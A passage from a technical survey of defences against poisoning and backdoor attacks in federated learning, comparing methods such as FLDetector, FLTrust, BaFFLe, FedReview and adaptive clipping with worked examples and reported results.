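| Steps used | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier score only | 87.0 / 96.3 | 88.6 / 85.6 | 73.3 / 50.0 |
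| With sign reversal | 86.7 / 1.8 | 89.3 / 1.8 | 74.4 / 8.2 |
| With sign reversal and pardoning | 87.7 / 3.5 | 90.4 / 0.5 | 76.2 / 4.7 |

With heterogeneous data, the outlier score alone failed, and reversing signs provided nearly all the protection. The score alone kept attack success below 1% when data were similar. Pardoning added about one point of accuracy on two of the heterogeneous datasets and nearly two on CIFAR-10, although attack success rose slightly on Fashion-MNIST. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, attack success was 2.5% with FedDLAD, 78.3% with FLAME, which adds clipping and noise to clustering, and 85.4% with plain averaging.

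Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, try to learn in advance how much honest clients differ. Training begins with 5, 10 or 15 rounds that the method assumes are free of attackers. In each of these rounds, the server compares the gradients of the last layer by cosine similarity, splits the clients into two clusters with k-means and keeps the larger, denser one. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that cluster, averaged over these rounds. From then on, it accepts a client with similarity score $s_i$ only if

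$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z$$

With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and z = 2, the server accepts scores from 0.4 to 0.8, so it rejects clients that are unusually similar or unusually different.

The tests used 50 clients with α = 0.5, and the malicious clients relabelled one class as another. On a dataset of darknet traffic, with five attack-free rounds and 25% of clients malicious, the model correctly classified 76.8% of examples from the attacked class. With Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME, it correctly classified less than 1%. The gap was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, at 92.3% against 88.8% for the best alternative. Some results are erratic. On the darknet data, Krum's figure rose from 36% with 5% of clients malicious to 60% with 10%, although more attackers should not improve it.

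GShield needs clean rounds to establish its baseline, although it does not need a clean dataset. An attacker who is present from the start can distort the baseline, and honest clients in the smaller cluster never contribute to it. The baseline could also become outdated as updates drift during training, and the experiments ran for only 50 or 100 rounds.

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) makes the same assumption as FoolsGold. The server reduces each client's last-layer update to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. It then splits the clients into two clusters with k-means and suspects the cluster whose members are more similar to each other on average. A second check compares each client's update with its own past updates. In the paper's description, the server removes a client only if both checks flag it, but in the pseudocode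 a flag from either check is enough, which would exclude more honest clients.

The server then checks the signs of the remaining updates for each weight. If positive and negative values nearly balance, it applies the average change with its sign reversed. For heterogeneous data, the server chooses the number of clusters from the data instead of always using two.

With 20 clients holding similar data, 30% of them malicious, STAR-FL reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 77.5% to 4.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.6%. FoolsGold left the attack success rate at 71.3%. The next table shows STAR-FL's clean accuracy and attack success rate at different levels of data heterogeneity.

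| Client data | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 90.0 / 3.6 | 72.6 / 4.1 |
| α = 1.0 | 88.2 / 9.1 | 56.3 / 10.6 |
| α = 0.5 | 79.2 / 20.1 | 42.7 / 13.0 |

Tabassum and Wu give no results for plain averaging at these two values of α, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from the defence.

### When the assumptions fail

The methods make different mistakes when no client is malicious, when attackers' updates do not resemble one another, and when honest clients' updates fall into groups. The table shows the results expected from how each method works, which the papers did not always test.

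| Method | Nobody is malicious | Attackers differ from one another | Honest clients form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auror | Keeps everyone unless some value splits widely | Can work if honest clients remain the largest group | Excludes smaller groups |
| FoolsGold | Can silence the most similar clients | Fails | Can silence members of tight groups |
| SignGuard | Excludes clients outside the largest group | Can work if honest clients remain the largest group | Excludes smaller groups |
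| DeepSight | Can keep everyone | Can work, because it also labels each update separately | Keeps groups with varied data |
| FedDLAD | Still reverses unusual values | Can work if their values are unusual | Pardons only clients that agree with the trusted average |
| GShield | Excludes clients outside the learned range | Can work if they fall outside the learned range | Learns its range from one group |
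| STAR-FL | Suspects the more similar cluster | Relies on its other two steps | May suspect the most uniform group |

The evidence on performance without attackers is clearest for SignGuard, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.1 points when clients had similar data. The FedDLAD and STAR-FL papers report no such test. When clients have similar data, STAR-FL's k-means step would flag some of them as suspicious in every round, even if all were honest.

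Attackers may also appear alone because the server selects only some clients in each round. Tabassum and Wu made 10% of their 20 clients malicious and selected ten clients per round, so both attackers took part in only about 24% of rounds. The other rounds had at most one attacker, and so no malicious group to detect by clustering. With the sign-based step alone, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 4.7%, compared with 3.2% for the whole method. On Fashion-MNIST, the sign-based step alone did better, at 1.3% compared with 2.3%.

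Natural groups of honest clients are the hardest case, because two hospitals with nearly identical patients can produce the same pattern of similarities between updates as two colluding clients. To tell them apart, the server needs other evidence, such as the clients' behaviour in earlier rounds or a small trusted dataset.

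## Checking clients against their past, trusted data or other clients

Besides the current round's updates, some detectors use what clients sent in earlier rounds, a small dataset that the server trusts, or the results of tests that other clients run on their own data.

### FLDetector: predicting the next update

FLDetector checks whether a client's updates are consistent from round to round. An honest client keeps the same data, so its gradient should change only because the model has changed. If $g_i^t$ is client i's gradient in round t, the mean value theorem gives

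$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the client's loss, averaged along the line between the two models. The server knows everything on the right except $H_i$, and it replaces this with one estimate, $\hat H$, for all clients. For a model with a single weight, it could divide the latest change in the average gradient by the latest change in the weight. If the gradient fell by 0.4 when the weight fell by 0.2, the curvature is about 2. For a large model, the server uses L-BFGS, an algorithm that works out the product $\hat H(w_t - w_{t-1})$ from several recent changes without ever writing out the matrix.

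The prediction is $\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H(w_t - w_{t-1})$, and the client's score is its average share of the prediction error over the last K rounds:

$$e_i^t = \lVert g_i^t - \hat g_i^t \rVert, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=t-K+1}^{t} \frac{e_i^r}{\sum_j e_j^r}$$

Averaging stops one unusual batch of data from giving an honest client a high score. The server then checks whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means and removes the group with the higher scores.

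If the estimated curvature is 2 and the model's only weight has just moved from 1.0 to 0.9, the server expects every client's gradient to fall by 0.2.

| Client | Last gradient | Prediction | New gradient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Honest, unusual data (curvature 5) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Malicious, reverses an honest gradient | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
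| Malicious, always sends the same value | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Malicious, trains faithfully on poisoned data | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

FLDetector catches the client that reverses its gradient because the reversed gradient moves the wrong way when the model changes. However, its score measures how inconsistent a client's updates are, not how harmful they are, so it misses the client with poisoned data, whose updates are perfectly consistent. The honest client with unusual data has a larger prediction error than two of the attackers because the shared curvature estimate does not fit that client.

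FLDetector's developers tested it on three benchmark datasets, where it accurately detected malicious clients under several model-poisoning attacks. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to do so when data were heterogeneous.

The method also needs clients to return, and a client that rejoins under a new identity starts with a clean record. If a client returns after 50 rounds, the model may have changed too much for a single curvature estimate to describe.

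A server can avoid this by comparing a client's update with past updates from all clients. FedLNS, which Li and colleagues designed for language models, does this with its stored signatures. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) introduces FedMAST, which compares features of each update with a history of accepted ones. The server either freezes this history or keeps adding low-risk updates to it. When a round looks suspicious, the server switches from plain averaging to a more robust procedure and keeps that round's updates out of the history, which makes it harder for an attacker to shift the baseline gradually. The paper assumes that attackers may know the method but cannot see the history or the thresholds.

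### Judging clients by the loss they report

Storing past updates takes a lot of space, whereas a client's training loss is a single number. Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have each client report its average loss $\ell_i^t$ along with its update. The server computes the relative change

$$\Delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

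where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 gives about 0.1, and a jump from 0.50 to 1.50 gives about 2. The server flags a client if Δ is above a high threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client if Δ is below a low threshold while the loss is still large, which may mean that the client is not really training.

Flagging a client sets its counter to M, and the counter falls by one in each round without a new flag. While the counter is above zero, the client's update has less weight in the average. With M = 3, one flag reduces the client's influence for three rounds, so a client that alternates between good and bad behaviour cannot regain its full weight immediately.

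Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with five clients, one of which manipulated its reported loss. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 84% with the detector and 41% with plain averaging. This difference is hard to interpret because plain averaging ignores reported losses, so a client that falsified only its loss would not have affected the averaged model. Either the client's update was also harmful or something else lowered the accuracy, and Bhaskar and colleagues do not say which. They also give no accuracy for training without an attack. MNIST is a weak test because, according to Khan and colleagues, it is intrinsically robust to poisoning. They found that about 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used no other dataset.

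The detector can only show that a client's reports are irregular, which helps to find clients that have a software fault or have stopped training. It is of little use against deliberate attacks, because the client supplies both the update and the loss, and the server cannot check that they match. The server would need data to calculate the loss itself.

### FLTrust: comparing updates with the server's own

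In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) give the server a small, clean reference dataset, typically of 100 examples. They argue that this is practical because a company can ask its staff to produce the examples, as Google did by having employees type on Gboard.

In each round, the server trains the current model on its reference dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $u_0$. Each client's trust score is

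$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(u_i, u_0)\big)$$

A client whose update points away from the server's gets a score of 0. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\, u_i$$

Suppose the server's update is (5, 0), which has length 5, and three clients reply.

| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
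|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | (4, 3) |
| B, honest | (6, −8) | 10 | 0.6 | (3, −4) |
| C, malicious | (−50, 0) | 50 | 0 | (−5, 0) |

The weighted sum is 0.8 × (4, 3) + 0.6 × (3, −4) = (5, 0). Dividing by the total trust of 1.4 gives (3.57, 0). A plain average would have been (−13.3, −1.7), which would have moved the model backwards.

If C sends (30, 40) instead, its trust score is 0.6 and its update still counts. Rescaling shortens the update to (3, 4), so the result is (3.4, 1.2), compared with (13.3, 11.7) for a plain average. FLTrust therefore limits but does not remove the damage from an update that points partly in the same direction as the server's.

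Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious by default. These are the test errors (in per cent) for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and heterogeneous data. For the backdoor attack, the second figure is the attack success rate.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Label flipping | 21 | 27 | 45 | 18 |
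| Fitted to trimmed mean and median | 81 | 72 | 75 | 20 |
| Fitted to FLTrust | 90 | 69 | 82 | 20 |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 90 / 100 | 22 / 96 | 25 / 96 | 18 / 2 |

The backdoor result may overstate how well FLTrust resists backdoors. The malicious clients multiplied their updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that enlargement. The paper tests no backdoor attack that avoids enlarging updates in this way.

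FLTrust needs both its exclusion of negative trust scores and its rescaling of updates. In tests by Cao and colleagues on unevenly split MNIST, allowing negative scores raised the error without an attack from 5% to 28%. Without rescaling, the backdoor attack raised the error to 94%. Training on the server's 100 examples alone gave a 21% error, so the clients still contributed a great deal. Adding the server's update to the average with full trust gave a 94% error under the attack tailored to FLTrust.

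FLTrust bases trust on the server's data, so it does not need an honest majority of clients. Under the attack designed for it, its errors stayed close to those of averaging without an attack with up to 60% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, and up to 40% on a set of activity recordings from 30 smartphone users.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model's distance from the best one is bounded for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which isn't true of neural networks, and that the clients' data and the reference data come from the same distribution. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{d/m_0}$, where d is the number of weights and $m_0$ the number of reference examples. For 1.7 million weights and 100 examples, this factor is about 130, so the bound is weak even for networks of that size.

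### When the reference data are skewed

Cao and colleagues tested skewed reference data by drawing an increasing share of the 100 examples from a single class. The figures are again percentage test errors on CIFAR-10.

| Share of examples from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 |
| Attack fitted to FLTrust | 20 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 |

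An error of 90% is no better than guessing among ten classes. A moderate skew in the reference dataset did little harm by itself, but it made attacks more effective at levels well below those that made training fail without attackers. A server that checks its reference dataset only by training without attackers could therefore miss the problem.

Overall error can also hide harm to honest minorities. Suppose the reference dataset contains only adult patients and the server's update is again (5, 0). A general hospital sends (4, 3) and gets a trust score of 0.8. A children's hospital sends (1.4, 4.8), which has the same length, and gets 0.28, so its patients have about a third as much influence. If it instead sends (−3, 4), it gets 0. This can happen in every round, so the final model may work badly for children even though no one attacked it. FLTrust also ignores the size of each client's dataset,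 so a children's hospital doesn't gain influence by having more patients.

This follows from the formula, but its extent in practice is unknown because the FLTrust experiments do not report accuracy for separate groups of clients. Adding children's records to the reference dataset would help if the server knew the group existed. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes SafeFL, in which the server generates the data for its checks instead of collecting it. This can avoid the cost of collection, but the generated data may underrepresent the same groups.

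### Rejecting updates that raise loss or error

A server with reference data can also test whether an update makes the model worse. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes two such tests, both adapted from methods for filtering training examples. In both, the server compares the aggregated model with and without a client's update. Error-rate-based rejection removes the updates that most increase the share of wrong predictions, and loss-based rejection removes those that most increase the loss. A robust aggregation rule then combines the remaining updates.

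The error rate is a coarse measure. With 100 reference examples, it can change only in steps of one percentage point, and removing one client out of 100 may not change a single prediction. The loss changes even when the predictions do not, so it can reveal smaller effects. Neither test is suited to detecting backdoors, because the reference examples contain no trigger.

The 2019 paper concluded that new defences were needed against its attacks, and Cao and colleagues note that rejection was ineffective in many cases. FLTrust makes fuller use of the same data. The tests reduce an update's effect to a single number, while FLTrust compares the update's direction across all the weights with that of the server's own update, and limits its length even if it passes. Both approaches rely on the server's examples, so an update that helps a group missing from those examples can fail either one.

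### BaFFLe: clients vote on the new model

Clients collectively hold far more varied data than a server can collect. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), clients use their data to check the new shared model for backdoors and vote on whether to accept it. They never see individual updates, so the method also works with secure aggregation.

The server sends the new model and the 21 most recently accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client runs all of them on its own data. For every class, the client measures how often each model misses examples of that class and how often the model wrongly assigns other examples to that class. The client then calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each change is a list of 20 numbers.

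A normal round changes the error rates only slightly, while a new backdoor tends to disturb those of one or a few classes. The client uses the local outlier factor to measure how isolated the latest change is from its nearest neighbours among the earlier changes. If this factor is higher than its average over recent accepted models, the client votes to reject the new model. If at least q clients vote to reject it, the server discards it and returns to the previous model.

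The threshold q has to satisfy two conditions. If b of the n voters are dishonest, q must exceed b, or they could reject a good model by themselves. It must also be no larger than the number of honest voters who notice a bad model. If a share ρ of honest voters miss the attack, this gives

$$b < q \le (1-\rho)(n-b), \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad b < \frac{(1-\rho)\,n}{2-\rho}$$

Andreina and colleagues designed attacks to evade the check, and up to half of the voters missed them in the experiments. With ten voters, the limit on b, the number of dishonest voters, is 3.75 when ρ = 0.4 and 3.33 when ρ = 0.5, so they estimate that BaFFLe tolerates three.

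With three dishonest voters and ρ = 0.4, only q = 4 satisfies both conditions. One false alarm from an honest voter would then let the dishonest ones block a good model. At q = 5, the default in the experiments, five of the seven honest voters would have to notice an attack. The experiments did not test this estimate, because a single malicious client carried out the attacks.

Random selection can also pick more malicious voters than the limit allows. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, ten randomly chosen voters include more than three malicious clients in about 11% of rounds. If only ten clients are malicious, this happens in less than 1% of rounds.

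Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on models that were already accurate. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model label cars against striped backgrounds as birds, and no voter had such pictures. On FEMNIST, it changed the label of a whole class. The number of earlier changes that voters compared strongly affected the results. These are the error rates when only clients voted and the server held 10% of the CIFAR-10 data or 1% of FEMNIST.

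| Earlier changes compared | CIFAR-10: good models rejected | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | FEMNIST: good models rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Andreina and colleagues chose 20 from these results. A new deployment would have no known attacks to tune this number on, and the wrong choice could leave it unprotected. Voting still clearly outperformed a check by the server alone, which rejected 11% to 19% of good CIFAR-10 models at the same setting. Clients missed at most 11% of attacks designed to evade the check, while the server alone missed up to 33%. Clients did better because an attacker can't easily predict how a model will behave on other people's data.

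BaFFLe rejects whole models rather than individual clients, so each rejection also discards the honest clients' work and leaves the attacker free to try again. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten take part per round, about 90% of rounds include at least one malicious client. If every malicious client attacked whenever selected, a perfect detector would almost stop training.

### FedReview: clients review each other's updates

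The server can keep the honest updates in a round only if reviewers examine each update separately. In *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the server sends all the updates to a second group of randomly chosen clients, who did not submit any. Each reviewer adds each update to the current model and measures the resulting loss on its own data. If clients' data are heterogeneous, the reviewer uses a sample with equal numbers from each class.

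Each reviewer takes the median loss μ and the median distance from it, σ, and counts the updates with a loss above μ + σ. It reports this count to the server and ranks the updates by loss. The server sets c to the median of the reported counts. Each reviewer's ranking counts as a vote against the c updates with the highest loss, and the server removes the c updates with the most votes.

Suppose a reviewer measures losses of 0.49, 0.51, 0.54, 0.56 and 2.00. The median is 0.54, and the distances from it are 0.05, 0.03, 0, 0.02 and 1.46. The median distance, σ, is 0.03. Only the last loss is above 0.57, the median plus σ, so the reviewer reports one suspicious update. If three honest reviewers vote against that update and two dishonest ones vote against another, the server correctly removes the first. If three of the five reviewers were dishonest, they could prevent its removal.

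Zheng and colleagues found that the method usually removed all malicious updates when fewer than half of the reviewers were dishonest. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten reviewers are chosen at random, at least five of the reviewers are malicious in about 2.5% of rounds.

The cut-off is strict enough to exclude honest updates. If the fifth loss in the example were 0.60, an ordinary value, it would still exceed 0.57 and the server would discard an honest update. When losses are spread symmetrically, about a quarter of updates exceed μ + σ even if every client is honest. Discarding them did no visible harm in Zheng and colleagues' tests without attackers, where FedReview matched plain averaging to within 0.6 points on all four datasets. But which updates look worst depends on the reviewers' data, so clients with unusual data could have their updates discarded repeatedly.

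In the main attack, 20% of clients were malicious and sent the average honest update, reversed and multiplied by five. Accuracy is given as a percentage.

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attacked | Best rival, attacked | FedReview, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 85.5 | 0.4 | 52.1 | 83.0 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 81.1 | 2.1 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
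| CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 66.2 | 84.6 |
| FEMNIST | 62.5 | 3.4 | 51.4 | 56.5 |

Reviewers can easily spot this attack because the reversed updates sharply raise the loss. Zheng and colleagues report that FedReview also limited an attack designed with knowledge of the method, but they give no figures for it. They also do not report recall or false-positive rates. The method targets attacks that lower overall accuracy. A backdoored update may have a normal loss on every reviewer's data, and unlike BaFFLe, FedReview does not check individual classes.

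### What each method requires

| Method | Stored between rounds | Must clients return? | Trusted data or people | Extra communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | Each client's last update and recent errors, plus recent model changes | Yes, for several rounds | None, but malicious clients must behave inconsistently | None |
| Loss trends | One loss and one counter per client | Yes | Clients' own reports | One number per client |
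| FLTrust | Reference dataset | No | About 100 clean, representative examples | None |
| Loss or error rejection | Reference dataset | No | Clean, representative examples | None |
| BaFFLe | The last 21 accepted models | No | At most three dishonest voters out of ten, by the paper's estimate | About 200 MB per voter, or 20 MB compressed |
| FedReview | Nothing | No | Fewer than half of reviewers dishonest | Every update to every reviewer |

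FLDetector's storage grows with the number of clients. An update for the small digit-recognition network with 1.7 million weights takes about 7 MB, so storing one from each of 100 clients takes 0.7 GB. For 300,000 phones it would take 2 TB, most of it for phones that never return.

The two peer-based methods put the burden on clients instead. Andreina and colleagues' figure of 200 MB is based on models of about 10 MB each, and a voter that took part recently downloads only the models it missed. With updates of the same size, ten FedReview reviewers would each download ten new updates, or 100 MB, every round. They would also see other clients' individual updates, which can reveal information about private training data. Ten hospitals might accept this under a contract, but it is hard to justify when the clients are phones belonging to strangers.

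FLTrust works without extra communication and does not need the same clients to return in later rounds, which makes it the easiest of these methods to run on phones. Its main drawback is that it needs a reference dataset that represents everyone the model is meant to serve, and the server cannot check this because it cannot look at the clients' data.

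## Clipping and mixing updates before aggregation

The detectors described so far select clients to exclude or down-weight, and they often select honest ones when clients' data differ. Pre-aggregation avoids this selection by applying the same procedure to every update before the server uses an aggregation rule such as the median. Clipping limits the length of each update. Mixing averages updates with one another, which brings honest ones closer together.

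### Norm clipping

Norm clipping shortens any update that is longer than a threshold C and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathrm{clip}_C(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert x\rVert}\right) x$$

Clipping to a maximum length of C = 2.5 shrinks the update (3, 4), which has length 5, to (1.5, 2). If the server then takes a plain average of n updates, no client can contribute a change longer than C/n in a round.

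*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. One of the 30 clients in each round was malicious and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Such an attacker usually enlarges its update so that it still has a large effect after being averaged with the other 29, and clipping limits how much it can do so. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A clipping threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits, even though the attacker knew the threshold and stayed within it. A threshold of 5 was too high to stop the attack alone, but adding a little random noise after clipping helped.

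Sun and colleagues do not say how to choose the clipping threshold. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), which studies clients that exchange updates without a server, notes that a low threshold discards much of what clients could learn from one another, while a high one lets attacks through.

Clipping also does not stop sign flipping that leaves an update's length unchanged. According to the survey *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), clipping is less effective against backdoors with a trigger than against label flipping, because the trigger barely changes the update's length. Servers therefore usually apply a robust aggregation rule after clipping.

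### How a fixed threshold can lose the guarantee

Clipping can weaken the aggregation rule that follows it. *Fixing by Mixing* calls a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n − f of the n updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average is at most κ times their spread. When all n − f honest clients send the same update, their spread is 0, so a robust rule must return that update exactly, which it can't do if clipping has already shortened the update.

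*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to prove that no fixed threshold preserves the property. Suppose the threshold is C = 1 and every honest client sends 2. Clipping turns each 2 into 1, so the median or any other robust rule returns 1. The error is 1 even though the honest clients agreed completely, so no value of κ is large enough.

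The same problem affects centred clipping, an aggregation rule that clips each update's difference from a guess v instead of the update itself:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the radius τ is 10, four honest clients send 0 and a malicious one sends 5. Starting from a guess of 0, the rule clips nothing because every update is within τ of the guess. It returns 1, although the honest clients again agreed completely.

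Karimireddy and colleagues found that centred clipping still did very well in their experiments, and they recommended using it in practice with a simple fixed radius. They left open the question of how to adjust the radius automatically.

Even a well-chosen radius leaves some bias. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, show that a clipped update still pulls the result towards itself. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 0, 2 and 2, and a malicious client sends 100. If the guess is the honest average, 1, their formula gives a radius of 2, and one step of centred clipping moves the result from 1 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues' own rule ignores updates beyond the radius, so the result stays at 1, but the rule returns to excluding clients.

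### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which Allouah and colleagues introduce, chooses a new threshold each round from the lengths of the updates. The server sorts the updates by length and calculates

$$k = \left\lfloor 2\,\frac{f}{n}\,(n-f) \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. It then clips the k longest updates to the length of the next longest.

With ten clients, up to two of them malicious, k is 3.2 rounded down to 3. If the updates have lengths 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 9 and 50, the server shortens the three longest to 2.0. If the malicious clients sent the updates of length 9 and 50, the server shortens only one honest update, from 2.2 to 2.0, a loss of about a tenth of its length.

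ARC clips fewer than n − f updates, so at least one honest update always keeps its full length. In the example where every honest client sends 2, the threshold is therefore at least 2, and the honest updates pass unchanged. Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule is (f, κ)-robust, adding ARC gives a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa + \frac{2f}{n-2f}$$

With 20 malicious clients among 100, this adds 0.67 to κ. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), so the new bound is at most three times the old one. The guarantee still holds but does not improve, so it cannot explain why ARC does so much better in experiments.

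Allouah and colleagues tested ARC on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client among 17. The table shows worst-case accuracy, in per cent. For each of five attacks, they recorded the highest accuracy reached during training, then took the lowest of the five. Without an attacker or a robust rule, accuracy was 76.5% at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075. In every run, the server also applied nearest neighbour mixing, described below, before the aggregation rule.

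| Aggregation rule | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| MultiKrum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

With ARC, the choice of aggregation rule made almost no difference. On MNIST with ten honest clients and one malicious one, ARC had little effect at α = 0.5 or above. At α = 0.1, where the data was more skewed, worst-case accuracy was just below 98% with ARC and under 65% without it, for both the trimmed mean and the geometric median. ARC also helped at α = 0.5 when there were many attackers. With seven malicious clients, accuracy was above 80% with ARC and below 40% without it. A fixed clipping threshold was much less dependable. With three malicious clients and extremely uneven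 data, it stopped sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping.

The likely explanation is that ARC limits how much an attacker can change the model. Because k is never below f, the clipping threshold, and therefore the aggregate, cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update. If training starts where honest gradients are small, malicious clients cannot move the model far in the early rounds.

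Allouah and colleagues checked this by multiplying the model's initial weights by up to 5, which worsens the starting point. ARC's advantage shrank as the multiplier grew, and at a multiplier of 5, accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC. Training without attackers did similarly badly at that multiplier, so ARC loses its advantage mainly where training fails even without attackers.

From a good starting point, ARC can also provably achieve a lower error than the general limits on robust learning allow, because those limits cover any starting point. However, the theorem has large constants and applies only when the share of malicious clients is within about 0.2% of the level at which all guarantees fail. The experiments show benefits far outside that range.

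### When attackers are the majority of a round

ARC and the aggregation rules that follow it need an honest majority among the clients they combine, but random selection does not always provide one. FedLNS handles rounds without an honest majority by comparing clients with stored signatures. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) uses clipping instead.

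In most rounds of their method, each selected client reports only how its gradient has changed since the previous model. The clipping threshold for that change is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \alpha_{t+1}\,\lVert w_{t+1} - w_t\rVert$$

where α here is a multiplier that the server sets, unrelated to the Dirichlet α. If the loss is smooth, a small step of the model can change an honest gradient only slightly, so a suitable multiplier leaves honest reports mostly intact. With a multiplier of 5 and a step of length 0.01, no report can count for more than 0.05. Occasionally the server asks a larger group for complete gradients and combines them with a robust rule, which still needs an honest majority in that group. Malinovsky and colleagues prove that training converges even if the server selects a single client in the other rounds and that client is sometimes malicious.

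*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests the method against attackers who, whenever they hold a majority, try to send the model back to its starting point. Without clipping, training did not converge. In a further test with other robust methods, no aggregation rule withstood the attack without clipping, and adding clipping never made results worse. The thesis notes that other attacks might hurt the clipped versions more.

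### Bucketing

Clipping changes the length of updates but does little to reduce differences in direction between honest clients' updates. Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing reduces these differences by averaging updates. The server shuffles the n updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies the aggregation rule to the averages.

Bucketing helps in the earlier example, where just over half of the honest clients hold +1 and the rest hold −1, so the median is +1 although the true mean is close to 0. With many clients and buckets of two (s = 2), about half of the buckets contain one client of each kind and average 0, a quarter average +1, and a quarter average −1. The median of these averages is usually 0. Clients are also reshuffled every round, so no honest client is permanently in the minority.

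Karimireddy and colleagues prove that averaging updates in random buckets of s updates makes the expected squared distance between honest buckets s times smaller than between honest updates. However, one malicious client can control the average of its bucket, so the malicious share of the aggregator's inputs can rise by a factor of up to s. With 20 clients, five of them malicious, and s = 2, the attackers can contaminate five of the ten buckets. A random shuffle puts all five attackers in different buckets about 52% of the time, and the median is then taken over buckets without an honest majority.

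In theory, s should therefore be the highest malicious share the rule can handle divided by the actual share, rounded down. If 20% of clients are malicious, s is 2 for the geometric median, which can handle up to half. For Krum, whose proof covers malicious shares below a quarter, s is 1, which means no bucketing.

The main experiments used a bucket size of s = 2 on unevenly divided MNIST. Training with centred clipping converged faster when Karimireddy and colleagues tried larger buckets, but they found that s = 2 can be enough. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after adding bucketing to their two earlier tests, one with no attackers and one where some clients copied an honest one.

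| Aggregation rule | No attack, alone | No attack, bucketing | Copying, alone | Copying, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
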